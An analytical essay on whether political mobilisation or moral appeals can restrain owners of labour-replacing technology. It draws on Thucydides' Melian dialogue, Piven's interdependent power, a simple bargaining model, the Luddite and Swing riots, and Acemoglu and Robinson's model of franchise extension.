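# Can political mobilisation or moral argument restrain the powerful when machines replace workers?

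## The dispute and how to test it

Technological displacement is the loss of work, pay or standing that people suffer when machines take over their tasks. It also weakens workers' power, because employers have less reason to listen to people they can replace. The power gap between two sides is the difference in what each can do to the other and how easily each can do without the other. A machine that does a worker's job widens the gap between that worker and the machine's owner.

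People on the weaker side can respond in two broad ways. They can mobilise, acting together in large numbers through strikes, votes, petitions, protest or lawsuits. They can also appeal to what is right, in moral arguments addressed to the powerful or to third parties who can put pressure on them. Writers have long disagreed about what either achieves. On the power view, moral arguments do nothing against a large power gap, and the powerful make concessions only when forced. On the mobilisation view, organised participation is the only means of influence most people have, and it has worked.

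### The power view

The classic statement comes from the Greek historian Thucydides. In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. Before attacking, the Athenian envoys told the island's leaders to pay tribute or be destroyed. The envoys refused to discuss justice, because right "is only in question between equals in power" (in the translation hosted online by Fordham University). So the Melians argued from Athens' own interest. They said that a shared habit of hearing appeals to fairness would protect Athens too if it ever fell, and that an attack would turn every neutral city into an enemy. The envoys answered that sparing a weak island would make Athens look weak to its existing subjects. The Melians then trusted in the gods and in Sparta, their mother city, which they expected to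 send help out of shame, but no help came. After a siege the Athenians killed the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

Thucydides composed the speeches in his history, so the Melian dialogue is better read as a theory than as a transcript. The theory is narrower than its reputation suggests. Without denying that justice exists, the Athenian envoys said that it matters in a negotiation only when neither side can simply take what it wants.

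Veitch (2025), a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, applies similar reasoning to AI companies in *Algorithmic A-Legality* and calls it "simply delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain them. Veitch argues that modern democracies give citizens equal votes but leave economic power in private hands, and that inequality has grown even in democracies whose elections work well. AI adds to the owners' advantage. Companies can move across borders while regulators cannot, and governments buy surveillance and security systems from the firms they are supposed to supervise. Veitch therefore calls looking to elections for a remedy the "democracy fallacy".

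Veitch's own historical examples are hard to reconcile with such an absolute verdict. Until the 1990s, for instance, English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence. This shows that law can protect arbitrary power for centuries, but also that it can stop doing so. Veitch answers that restraining the owners of AI in the same way would mean discarding property, rights and legal personality, which hold a capitalist economy together. That may be true of abolishing private control over AI, but it is much less obviously true of a severance payment, a tax, or a rule about what an employer may do with a chatbot.

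The most deterministic version comes from people who stand to gain from automation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who wrote *The future of AI is already written*, founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They argue that technologies emerge once their prerequisites exist, whoever happens to be working on them. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. In their view, societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States nearly did with nuclear power, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. They put AI in the second group and conclude that efforts to steer it "will only delay the inevitable".

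The post ends with a recruitment notice, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't refute its argument. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, makes the better objection that the argument assumes humanity will always be as badly coordinated as it is now. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can choose to speed up some technologies relative to others. The historical evidence also has a gap, because simultaneous invention shows that somebody would have found the aluminium process, but not who would own the smelters, what they would pay, or what rules they would work under.

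The strongest version of the power view applies even if the powerful mean well. People with a good alternative to an agreement have little reason to make concessions for one, and those who make them anyway, out of decency, risk losing ground to competitors who do not.

### The mobilisation view

Frances Fox Piven, an American sociologist who has studied protest movements and worked in them, provides the theory behind the mobilisation view. In a presidential address published in the American Sociological Review (2008), Piven observed that most accounts of power list resources such as money, weapons, office and prestige. Since the people at the top hold most of these things, such accounts imply that they will win. Piven granted that they "usually do prevail". But striking workers won labour protections, and the American civil rights movement dismantled legal segregation. A theory based on resources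 cannot easily explain why people without any ever win.

Piven's explanation is "interdependent power". Social life depends on cooperation, so people who contribute something others rely on have power because they can withdraw it. Factory owners depend on assembly-line workers, landlords on tenant farmers, and office-holders on voters. Strikes and elections both use this power. In an interview with Democracy Now! (2022), Piven described mass refusal as "still the main lever" through which ordinary Americans change politics.

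Piven gives several reasons why this power is hard to use. People usually have to break rules, many of which exist to stop them. They have to recognise that others depend on them, even though entrepreneurs usually get the credit and cleaners are overlooked. They have to coordinate, then hold out through lost wages and reprisals, often against the wishes of a family, church or party. Owners face fewer of these obstacles, and a single employer may not need to organise at all.

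The AI Now Institute, an American research and advocacy group, applies this outlook to AI, which it calls "a fight about power, not progress". It urges campaigners to organise workers, oppose data centres locally, and tie AI to everyday grievances about prices and pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, also argues that AI's effects on workers will depend on the balance of power in labour markets rather than on the technology itself.

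Both camps think that power decides the outcome, but they disagree about whether ordinary people have any and how long they will keep it. Piven was optimistic in 2008 because globalisation seemed to create new dependencies as fast as it destroyed old ones. A company that moved production abroad no longer depended on its workers at home, but it came to depend on other workers, on shipping and on communications. When Peruvian copper miners struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York rose to an 11-month high. Automation might break that pattern because it replaces workers with machines, which cannot strike.

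### What machines do to a bargain

Suppose a firm earns 100 with its workers and 40 without them. Each side's fallback is what it gets if they reach no agreement, which is 40 for the firm and, say, 0 for the workers. Agreeing creates a gain of 100 − 40 − 0 = 60. If they split the gain equally, the workers get 30 and the firm gets 40 + 30 = 70.

Now the firm buys machines that let it earn 90 without the workers. The gain from agreeing falls to 10, and the workers' half of it to 5. Their pay has fallen by five-sixths, even though they are as skilled and work as hard as before, and nobody's moral claim has changed.

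| Situation | Firm's fallback | Workers' fallback | Gain from agreeing | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| After the machines | 90 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| After the machines, if dropping the workers would cost the firm 30 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| After the machines, with a public income of 20 for people without work | 90 | 20 | none | 20 | 90 |

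The lower half of the table adds mobilisation. If a blockade, a boycott, a lawsuit or a new tax would cost the firm 30 when it drops its workers, its fallback falls from 90 to 60 and the workers' share rises back to 20. The threat does not have to depend on the workers' usefulness. If the workers instead have a public income of 20 and the firm's fallback stays at 90, the two fallbacks add up to 110, more than the 100 that the firm and the workers can make together. They therefore strike no bargain and the workers lose their jobs, but the workers receive 20 instead of the 5 they could have negotiated. The firm's 90 is before any tax that pays for the scheme.

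The equal split is an assumption. A patient side can hold out for more, and an employer with a conscience can settle for less. But the size of the gain limits how much an employer can give within the bargain. An employer who gives workers the whole gain pays 60 before the machines arrive and 10 afterwards. Paying more than 10 would then leave the employer worse off than having no workers, so the extra money would be a gift.

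Competition between firms further limits how far bargaining can restrain automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models workers who win a severance payment for each task their employer automates. The payment reduces what the employer saves, so the employer automates less. But laid-off workers also spend less, and much of that loss falls on other firms, which are not represented in the negotiations. Severance would correct this only if it replaced all of the lost income. Firms could in principle agree to automate less, but in the model an agreement among so many parties does not last.

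The same problem arises in practice under American law. Marty Manley, a former union organiser and Assistant US Secretary of Labor, explains in American Compass that unions can bargain with at best one company at a time, so a unionised company resists any limit on technology that its rivals don't face. Some unions have won a say over new technology, but Manley regards them as exceptions. About 35% of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in 1954, but unions now represent fewer than 6%.

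### Kinds of leverage

Leverage is the ability to make someone worse off by refusing, disrupting, voting or suing. In the table, it is anything that worsens the firm's fallback. Some kinds of leverage survive better than others when machines replace workers.

Withholding work is the most direct form of pressure and the most exposed to automation. A strike costs the employer the difference between what it earns with the workers and what it earns without them, and machines shrink that difference.

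People do not need jobs to cause disruption. Indigenous highlanders in Bolivia repeatedly blocked the roads to La Paz, and successive governments fell. Farmers south of Calcutta refused to sell land for a petrochemical plant, and the authorities shelved the plan, at least for a time. Piven gives both examples and adds that fourteen of the farmers were shot dead. A government that does not need the protesters' labour loses little by hurting them.

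People can vote without having a job, and their votes matter because politicians need majorities. How closely legislators follow the wishes of ordinary voters is a separate question. The law also gives people claims that courts will enforce regardless of what their employer thinks, but it often needs organised people behind it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how collective bargaining turns minimum legal rights into enforceable rules for a particular workplace, and how scattered platform work and a lack of technical expertise prevent it from reaching many workers.

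The last kind is reputation, which works through customers, staff and investors. Manley's example is the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' group that pressed large American fast-food and grocery chains to pay slightly more for produce and to buy only from farms that signed a code of conduct. The chains did not employ the farmworkers, and the group put pressure on them as businesses that sell to the public.

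These kinds of leverage reinforce one another. Piven notes that governments are more willing to conciliate strikers when they fear voters who sympathise with the strikers, and more willing to send troops when they do not. Mass strikes in the 1930s won American unions their basic legal rights, and in later decades the unions' influence in elections helped protect some of those rights.

### Three routes for moral argument

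Even if leverage has such a large effect, moral argument could still matter in three ways, each requiring different evidence.

Moral argument could change the minds of the powerful. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries this on fellow rich people in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He defends heavier taxation "on basic moral grounds", then warns billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". One sentence is weak evidence, but the added warning suggests that Amodei, who believes in the moral case, did not expect it to be enough on its own.

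Protest could win over third parties. In *Protest as a Political Resource*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1968) analysed groups that want something from a target but have nothing the target wants in return. Such a group cannot bargain, but it can use press coverage to reach people whose opinion the target cares about. In Lipsky's illustration, fifteen people sitting in a mayor's office have no hold over the mayor, but the voters who read about them may. Visible sacrifice helps. When poor families from Mississippi made the long bus journey to Washington to defend a preschool programme, the effort earned them a hearing that a protest at home might not have. However, the onlookers may not come to the group's aid, as Sparta did not, or officials may satisfy them with reassuring words while giving the protesters little of substance.

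Finally, moral argument could hold a movement together. Poor people's movements can seldom pay their members, so their leaders offer intangible rewards, such as the sense of taking part in something just. A shared conviction that "we built this" also helps people see that others depend on them, which Piven treats as a condition of any mass refusal. But moral language can also discourage resistance. Piven recalls Methodist preachers who threatened English machine-breakers with eternal punishment.

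Only the appeal to the powerful competes directly with the power view. The other two routes produce leverage, so a defender of the power view can accept both. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, whom Modern Age quotes, thought politics would always be "an area where conscience and power meet", and in practice the two are hard to separate. The useful evidence is when the powerful gave way and how much they gave up. Conscience is a plausible explanation if they gave way before anyone could hurt them, or gave up more than they would have lost by resisting, but a weaker one if they gave way the week after a strike began.

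### Four grades of constraint

"It worked" can mean very different things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from people having different things in mind. The outcomes of the cases fall into four grades:

1. Delay. The owners do what they planned, but later.
2. Compensation. The owners go ahead, and the people who lose by it receive money, retraining or something else of value.
3. Binding terms of use. An enforceable rule limits what the owners may do with the technology. A pledge that a company can withdraw at will does not qualify.
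4. Control over the direction or ownership of the technology. The people affected help to decide what gets built, or own a share of it. A lasting ban belongs here; a ban that lapses after two years is a delay.

The order reflects how much control over the decision shifts, not how much good this does. A ten-year delay can keep a 55-year-old worker employed until retirement, while a weakly enforced rule might not.

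Sorting outcomes this way shows that the two camps disagree about whether societies can forgo a technology. Barnett and colleagues say they cannot, but concede that societies may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, so even a hundred examples of severance pay would not count against their thesis. Lipsky's work suggests, for a different reason, that success also depends on the goal, since protest may succeed more often when it tries to block a decision than when it tries to produce a new policy.

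The form of a concession can be misleading. Workers in Germany and most of Scandinavia elect members of company boards, which looks like a share of control, but the studies that Manley cites find that this raises investment and leaves pay and layoffs about the same. Concessions can also weaken over time. The gains that Black Americans made after the Civil War were almost wholly reversed, as Logos' *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, a review of one of Piven's books, points out, and the labour victories of the 1930s eroded over seven decades. Yet the constitutional amendments of the 1860s stayed in force, and the civil rights movement used them almost a century later. Because the effect of a concession can change this much, any grade given to it should state the date it applies to.

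### Why these cases

The cases differ in who held which kind of leverage. The English machine-breakers faced losing their work to machines and had no vote, and the suffrage campaigns show how people without the vote won it. The British campaign against slavery is the case most likely to show moral argument working, since most of the campaigners were not themselves enslaved. Dockworkers could halt a country's trade by stopping work at a few quays. Screenwriters and actors bargained over AI while studios still needed them. Oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment in what rulers do when they depend little on their people's work. The fights of 2025 and 2026 over data centres, AI legislation and the conduct of AI companies test the same kinds of leverage on AI itself, although their outcomes are recent and some will not last.

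These cases are not a random sample. People remember movements that won, or that lost spectacularly, and forget petitions that nobody answered. Thucydides wrote a dialogue for Melos but none for the other islands, which submitted to Athens. Piven lists only successful American movements, and concedes that research on what movements change remains thin. Lipsky noted that movement leaders have their own reasons to keep up the belief that protest works. We therefore cannot use the cases to estimate how often mobilisation succeeds. We can use them to refute claims that contain "never" or "always", since one good counterexample is enough. We can also examine the mechanism in each case: who depended on whom, how much resistance would have hurt the powerful, and whether the concession would have come anyway.

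## The English machine-breakers, 1811–1832

English textile workers of the early nineteenth century had little formal power. Acemoglu and Johnson estimate in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 punished workers for forming any kind of association (Marxists Internet Archive, *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*) and stayed in force until 1824. Factory owners who agreed not to hire each other's workers faced no such punishment. A weaver whose pay was falling could lawfully do little except ask Parliament for help.

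### Asking Parliament

Cotton weavers worked at handlooms, mostly at home, and merchants paid them by the piece. Piece rates had been falling since about 1800. In May 1808 George Rose, a government minister, proposed a bill to set a legal minimum. According to Hansard, the published record of Parliament's debates, Rose did not believe in minimum wages and was acting at the request of the weavers, with their employers' consent. Several speakers expressed sympathy but opposed the bill. Davies Giddy argued that high pay had drawn too many people into weaving and that a guaranteed minimum would draw in more. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the wartime closure of foreign markets and predicted that employers would dismiss workers. Rose dropped the proposal the same day.

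The weavers tried again in February 1809. Giddy wanted to dismiss their petition at once because he thought it kinder to end their hopes (Hansard records him calling this "lenity"). Rose suggested letting magistrates set pay rates, as they already did for silk weavers. The Commons accepted the petition but did nothing about it.

In May 1811 more than 40,000 people signed a petition in Manchester, and 6,000 or 7,000 signed one in Bolton. The Bolton petitioners wrote that a third of their looms were idle and that weavers with work earned on average no more than five shillings a week (Hansard). The Manchester petitioners also wanted the government to revoke the Orders in Council, wartime trade rules that had led the United States to restrict trade with Britain. A committee replied in June. It lamented the distress, but held that interfering with the freedom of trade would violate "general principles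 of the first importance", and that public money would be "utterly inefficacious" (Hansard). Later that month Colonel Stanley, who had presented the Bolton petition, told the Commons that 25,400 people in and around Manchester had received parish relief that year. He had no remedy to propose, but thought the petitioners would be glad that the House had given them its "serious attention" (Hansard).

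The weavers also tried to revive an Elizabethan requirement that magistrates set wages in many trades, including weaving. Magistrates had long since stopped doing so. When Parliament moved to repeal the requirement in 1813, Bolton and other Lancashire towns petitioned to keep it. The economic history *The Industrial Revolution* finds no sign that the Commons looked into how repeal would affect the only class of people who had written to them about it.

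Many members sincerely believed that a minimum wage would hurt the weavers, and Giddy was right that the trade was overcrowded. That belief explains less well why Parliament also refused them relief money. It had recently voted aid for Portuguese civilians whom the French army had ruined, and Peel, who had opposed the minimum wage in 1808, cited that aid in 1811 as a reason to help the weavers too. The petitioners got one thing they had asked for when the government withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812, after merchants and manufacturers had campaigned against them.

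### Frame-breaking and the gallows

Late in 1811 workers in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade began smashing knitting frames at night. They signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd, so people called them Luddites. By 1812 the attacks had spread to the cotton districts of Lancashire and to Yorkshire, where croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, feared the new shearing frames.

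The Luddites were less hostile to machinery than their modern reputation suggests. Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952) points out that the Midlands Luddites attacked old frames as well as new ones, to make employers give way on wages and other matters. In a letter reproduced in Randall's *Engines of Mischief*, the writers threatened to burn the places that housed a Mr Lewis's machines unless he paid the people working them better.

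Hobsbawm also quotes the town clerk of Nottingham, who explained the tactic in 1814. Some knitters owned their frames and could hurt a firm by stopping work. But most firms owned the frames and rented them out, which gave them "entire control of their workmen". In that case, breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on the firm. It also guaranteed a stoppage among people scattered across villages with no strike fund, since nobody could take over the work on a broken frame.

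The government sent 12,000 troops, a larger force than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808. It also proposed to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The existing penalty, under an Act of 1788, was transportation to a penal colony for 7 to 14 years. Even a supporter of the bill told the Commons that he recommended it "not in the certainty, but in the hope" that it would work (Hansard).

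The poet Lord Byron, who came from Nottinghamshire, attacked the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, on 27 February 1812. Hansard printed it in full. Byron said that only "absolute want" could have driven honest people to such crimes, and that he had seen nothing so wretched in the most oppressed provinces of Turkey. He argued that a tenth of the money given to Portugal would have made the soldiers and the gallows unnecessary. He also argued that witnesses who had kept silent when the penalty was transportation were unlikely to speak when it was death. He reminded the peers that the "mob" who worked their fields and manned their navy could also defy them. He concluded that a court would need "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" to convict a starving man under such a law.

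Lord Holland, who also opposed the bill, was astonished that no minister replied. The Lord Chancellor later said that the rioters were mistaken and the new machines were good for them. Lord Lauderdale, who was on Byron's side, agreed with the Lord Chancellor about the machines. Lord Grenville pointed out that nobody had ever used the 1788 law, so ministers could not know that it had failed. The opponents then moved to adjourn the debate for a few days, lost by 32 votes to 17, and let the bill through its second reading without another vote. The peers who spoke against the bill were already critics of the government. Nothing in the debate suggests that Byron changed anybody's mind, and there were few voters outside Parliament for him to win over.

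The Frame Breaking Act became law on 20 March 1812. According to Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812*, the authorities hanged about 60 to 70 Luddites while it was in force, but apparently none under the Act, because judges preferred older laws. The history site Executed Today describes the worst of the hangings, at York in January 1813, when the authorities hanged three men for murdering a wool manufacturer and, the following week, fourteen more for an attack on Rawfolds Mill and other offences. In 1814 Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation for up to life. The change was hardly a concession to Byron, since the 1812 Act was due to expire within weeks.

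### What happened to the weavers' pay

The weavers' fears about their pay came true. Acemoglu and Johnson, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give the best available figures for the cotton industry, with wages in old pence (240 to the pound).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
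| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, more than halved in fourteen years. By 1820 it was about a quarter of its level in the trade's best years, before 1800. A parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income would buy, and its figures imply a fall of almost two-thirds between 1797–1804 and 1818–1825. The estimates are rough, because earnings varied with output and weavers seeking help had reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses described the same decline.

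Spinning machinery had created the good years by making yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased the demand for weavers. People who lost work in spinning could therefore move into a booming weaving trade. When the power loom arrived, weavers had no comparable trade to move into, and cotton factories did not grow fast enough to employ them. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. In *The Making of the English Working Class*, which Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, the historian E. P. Thompson (1963) describes how a weaver who entered a mill lost control of his own time and fell in status to a mere "hand".

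But the power loom can explain only part of the collapse. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when about 240,000 people still wove by hand. In the first decade of the century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Weavers' pay was falling well before machines could have replaced many of them. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so merchants could replace one weaver with another, and the war repeatedly closed their markets. Competition from the power loom became much more severe in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver. In 1827 a parliamentary committee on emigration from the United Kingdom wrote that the change to power looms was in "gradual but certain progress".

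The weavers' experience may have changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. Ricardo, the leading economist of the day and a member of Parliament, told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main work explaining that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". That year he wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work of labour, "there would be no demand for labor". Ricardo had read and rejected the same argument in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson think that events persuaded him, probably including the weavers' protests and what he heard on a committee about poor relief. They admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Parliament did not change its policy. Handloom weavers in Stockport were still petitioning for a minimum wage in 1823 (Hansard), and in 1828 a speaker in the Commons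 called the idea "inadmissible in principle" (Hansard).

### Captain Swing

The largest wave of machine-breaking came from farm labourers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, was the main winter work in much of the countryside, and before mechanisation it provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold if driven by horses and tenfold if driven by water. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and over the next two years more than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also burned farm buildings and drove out the officials who ran poor relief. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) recounts that they sent landlords and farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing".

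The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of them, but it hanged 19 people and transported about 480 to Australia.

The riots had many possible causes besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, revolutions had just broken out in France and Belgium, and landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers once kept animals. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines mattered. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, mostly notices of farms for sale or makers' lists of customers, and added machines recorded in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one. After allowing for population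 density, the share of farm workers and distance from the first riots, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This pattern alone does not prove that machines caused the riots. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some unmeasured grievance might have been more common in places with machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with unrest, and chose clay soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Other things equal, a parish entirely on heavy clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no clay. If the soil affected riots only through the machines,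 dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine, about 6.4 riots. The estimate is 6.6 when it also allows for differences between regions.

The method fails if wheat-growing parishes had some other reason to riot in 1830, such as being hit harder by the poor harvest. But parishes on light and heavy soils had similar populations, occupations and spending on poor relief, and similar amounts of unrest before 1830, so the evidence that the machines were a cause is fairly convincing.

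The size of the effect is harder to accept. The data contain about 600 machines, and at 6.4 riots each they would account for some 3,800 riots, more than took place. This is probably because most machines never appeared in print. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but a machine had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the true effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still more than twice the average number of riots per parish.

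Labourers rioted less over machines where they had other options. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to such small groups. The comparisons fit the bargaining model, in which a worker with better alternatives loses less when a machine arrives.

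### Did the riots stop the machines?

Hobsbawm thought the Swing riots were probably the most effective machine-breaking of all. The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". Caprettini and Voth reported in the summary of a 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas with riots. The published paper omits this finding. The omission doesn't necessarily mean the finding was wrong, since the journal prints only short papers, but it leaves the finding with weaker support than the rest of their work.

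A lasting effect is plausible because many owners did not fight for their machines. In parts of Wiltshire, farmers put their threshing machines outside for the rioters to destroy. Magistrates in many places advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked the magistrates and told them that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. Hobsbawm argues that small employers often bought new machines only to keep up with larger rivals, and that many machines were not yet clearly profitable. A modest threat is enough to deter someone who gains little from a machine, but it was much less likely to deter a cotton manufacturer in the 1820s, when the power loom was becoming highly profitable.

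### Defeat, or "collective bargaining by riot"?

Hobsbawm agreed with the traditional verdict that the machine-breakers could not stop industrial capitalism, but he thought this was the wrong test for most of what they did. For at least a century, British workers had smashed machines, burned materials and damaged employers' property as an ordinary way of settling disputes over pay. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". Riots in the Northumberland coalfield in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise, and riots in 1765 won miners the freedom to choose a new employer when their yearly contracts ended. As late as 1829, a colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that cutting miners' wages would put the mines and machinery at risk.

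The silk weavers of Spitalfields, in London, wrecked looms in the 1760s to stop pay cuts, and from 1773 the law had magistrates fix their rates. Rose suggested the same arrangement in 1809 for the cotton weavers, who had petitioned peacefully and got nothing. The comparison favours the power view, though Parliament had also become more committed to free markets by then.

Hobsbawm wrote to defend the early labour movement, and his examples are mostly successes. But he acknowledged that where machines spread slowly, he could not tell how much was due to the rioters and how much to employers who did not want the machines anyway. His account also shows why machine-breaking stopped working. When weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, the government in London regretted the arrests, urged both sides to talk and helped the weavers to petition. Parliament then approved an agreement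 that gave them most of what they wanted. From the 1790s the government sided firmly with employers. Breaking machines makes it expensive for owners to do without workers, but a government can remove that expense by sending 12,000 soldiers and hanging machine-breakers.

On the scale of four grades of constraint, the cotton weavers' petitions for a minimum wage and for relief did not achieve even a delay. The Luddites of 1811 to 1813 won no lasting limit on machinery. Wiltshire shearmen, who finished cloth by hand, did better with a campaign of arson and mill-wrecking in 1802. Petitioners complained in 1816 that the machines the shearmen had opposed were now spreading in Trowbridge, where there had been none during the war, which suggests a delay of about a decade. The Swing rioters also won a delay, probably a longer one, along with wage rises too brief to count as real compensation. None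 of the campaigns against new machines produced binding terms of use. Farmers who gave up threshing machines did so out of fear or indifference and remained free to buy new ones.

Thompson warned against judging people only by whether later events proved them right, since they lived through the change and later generations did not. The Swing riots may also have had a larger, unintended effect by frightening Parliament into passing the Reform Act of 1832.

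## How workers got the vote

Between 1832 and 1928 the British Parliament extended the right to vote from a small minority to almost every adult. Its reasons are not obvious, because the members who passed the early reforms owed their seats to the existing voters or to rich patrons, and many of them expected poorer voters to raise their taxes. Lord Elcho, a leading opponent of reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

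The best-known explanation, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), is that elites shared power because they feared a revolution. Promising the poor money in the future would not have been enough, because the elite could break the promise once the danger had passed. Giving them the vote reduced this commitment problem because a vote is harder to take back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) points out that the poor also have a commitment problem, since they cannot credibly promise to compensate an elite that has already given up power.

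### Why handouts may not be enough

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority. Wealth includes land, machines and skills, and each unit earns A per year. Owners can move their wealth into untaxed production at home, where each unit earns a smaller amount, B. This limits taxation, because at any rate above (A − B)/A all owners would move their wealth there. The government divides tax revenue equally among everyone.

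Each year has four steps:

1. Both sides learn whether the poor could gain from a revolution. In a threatening year, which comes with probability q, a revolution would leave a share μ of the country's wealth intact for the poor to divide. In a quiet year it would leave nothing.
2. The elite either gives everyone the vote, permanently, or keeps power and decides how heavily to tax itself this year.
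3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, and the rich lose everything.
4. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax.

Suppose the poor are 80% of the population and own 1 each, while the rich own 16 each. Average wealth is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. Let A be 1, B be 0.6 and μ be 0.4, so the highest workable tax rate is 40%.

| Situation | Poor person's yearly income | Rich person's yearly income |
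|---|---|---|
| Elite rule, no handout | 1 | 16 |
| Elite rule, largest possible handout | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Democracy | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| After a revolution | 2 | 0 |

In a democracy, a poor person keeps 0.6 after tax and receives 1.6, which is 40% of the average income of 4, for a total of 2.2. After a revolution, 40% of the wealth survives and is divided among the poor, who are 80% of the population, so each gets 0.4 × 4 / 0.8 = 2.

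The poor also care about later years. With a discount factor of 0.9, they value next year's income at 90% of this year's, so an income of 1 every year forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. On this scale, elite rule without handouts is worth 10 to a poor person, a revolution 20 and democracy 22.

Suppose that in a threatening year the elite offers the largest possible handout, which adds 1.2 to each poor person's income. If the threat never returned, the offer would be worth only 10 + 1.2 = 11.2, and the poor would revolt, because a revolution is worth 20. If the threat and the handout return in a fraction q of later years, the offer is worth 11.2 + 10.8q, which reaches 20 when q is about 0.81. Handouts can therefore prevent a revolution only if the threat returns at least that often. If it returns less often, the elite has to offer something that will outlast the threat.

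In the model, the elite would gladly promise a handout every year if the promise could prevent a revolution. But stopping the payments in the first quiet year would save each rich person 4.8, and the poor could do nothing about it until they could next threaten a revolution. The poor therefore get the vote if they can threaten the elite only now and then. If they are organised well enough to threaten it almost constantly, they get handouts instead, because the elite will have to keep paying.

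Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under Otto von Bismarck, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the franchise. The comparison is imperfect because German men over 25 could already vote for the national parliament from the early 1870s. But that parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote.

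The original paper stated that below the threshold the elite always extends the franchise when a threat appears. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrected this proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) discussed the correction. To see where the proposition fails, suppose q is 0.5 and the poor are sure of getting the vote at the next threat. They would accept a handout this year, because the vote is probably not far off. The elite would then offer only a handout, and would do the same at the next threat, so the poor would have been wrong to expect the vote.

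The only stable outcome in this range involves chance. When q is 0.5, the elite extends the vote at about 38% of threats, and the poor occasionally revolt when they get only a handout. In the example, the vote is certain only if q is below about 0.31. Above that, its probability at each threat falls steadily, reaching zero at 0.81. More frequent threats still make handouts more likely, but the elite no longer always avoids a revolution.

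The result also depends heavily on μ. If better repression makes a revolution so destructive that μ falls to 0.15, the poor would get 0.15 × 4 / 0.8 = 0.75 each from revolting, less than the 1 they already have. The elite then concedes nothing, however often the poor are angry. If μ is above 0.44, the poor prefer a revolution even to democracy. The elite therefore shares power only when the poor would revolt without the vote but not with it.

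In this argument, the poor have leverage because they can threaten to seize wealth, not because the rich need their labour. That leverage could therefore outlast their jobs, unless machines also made repression cheap and reliable.

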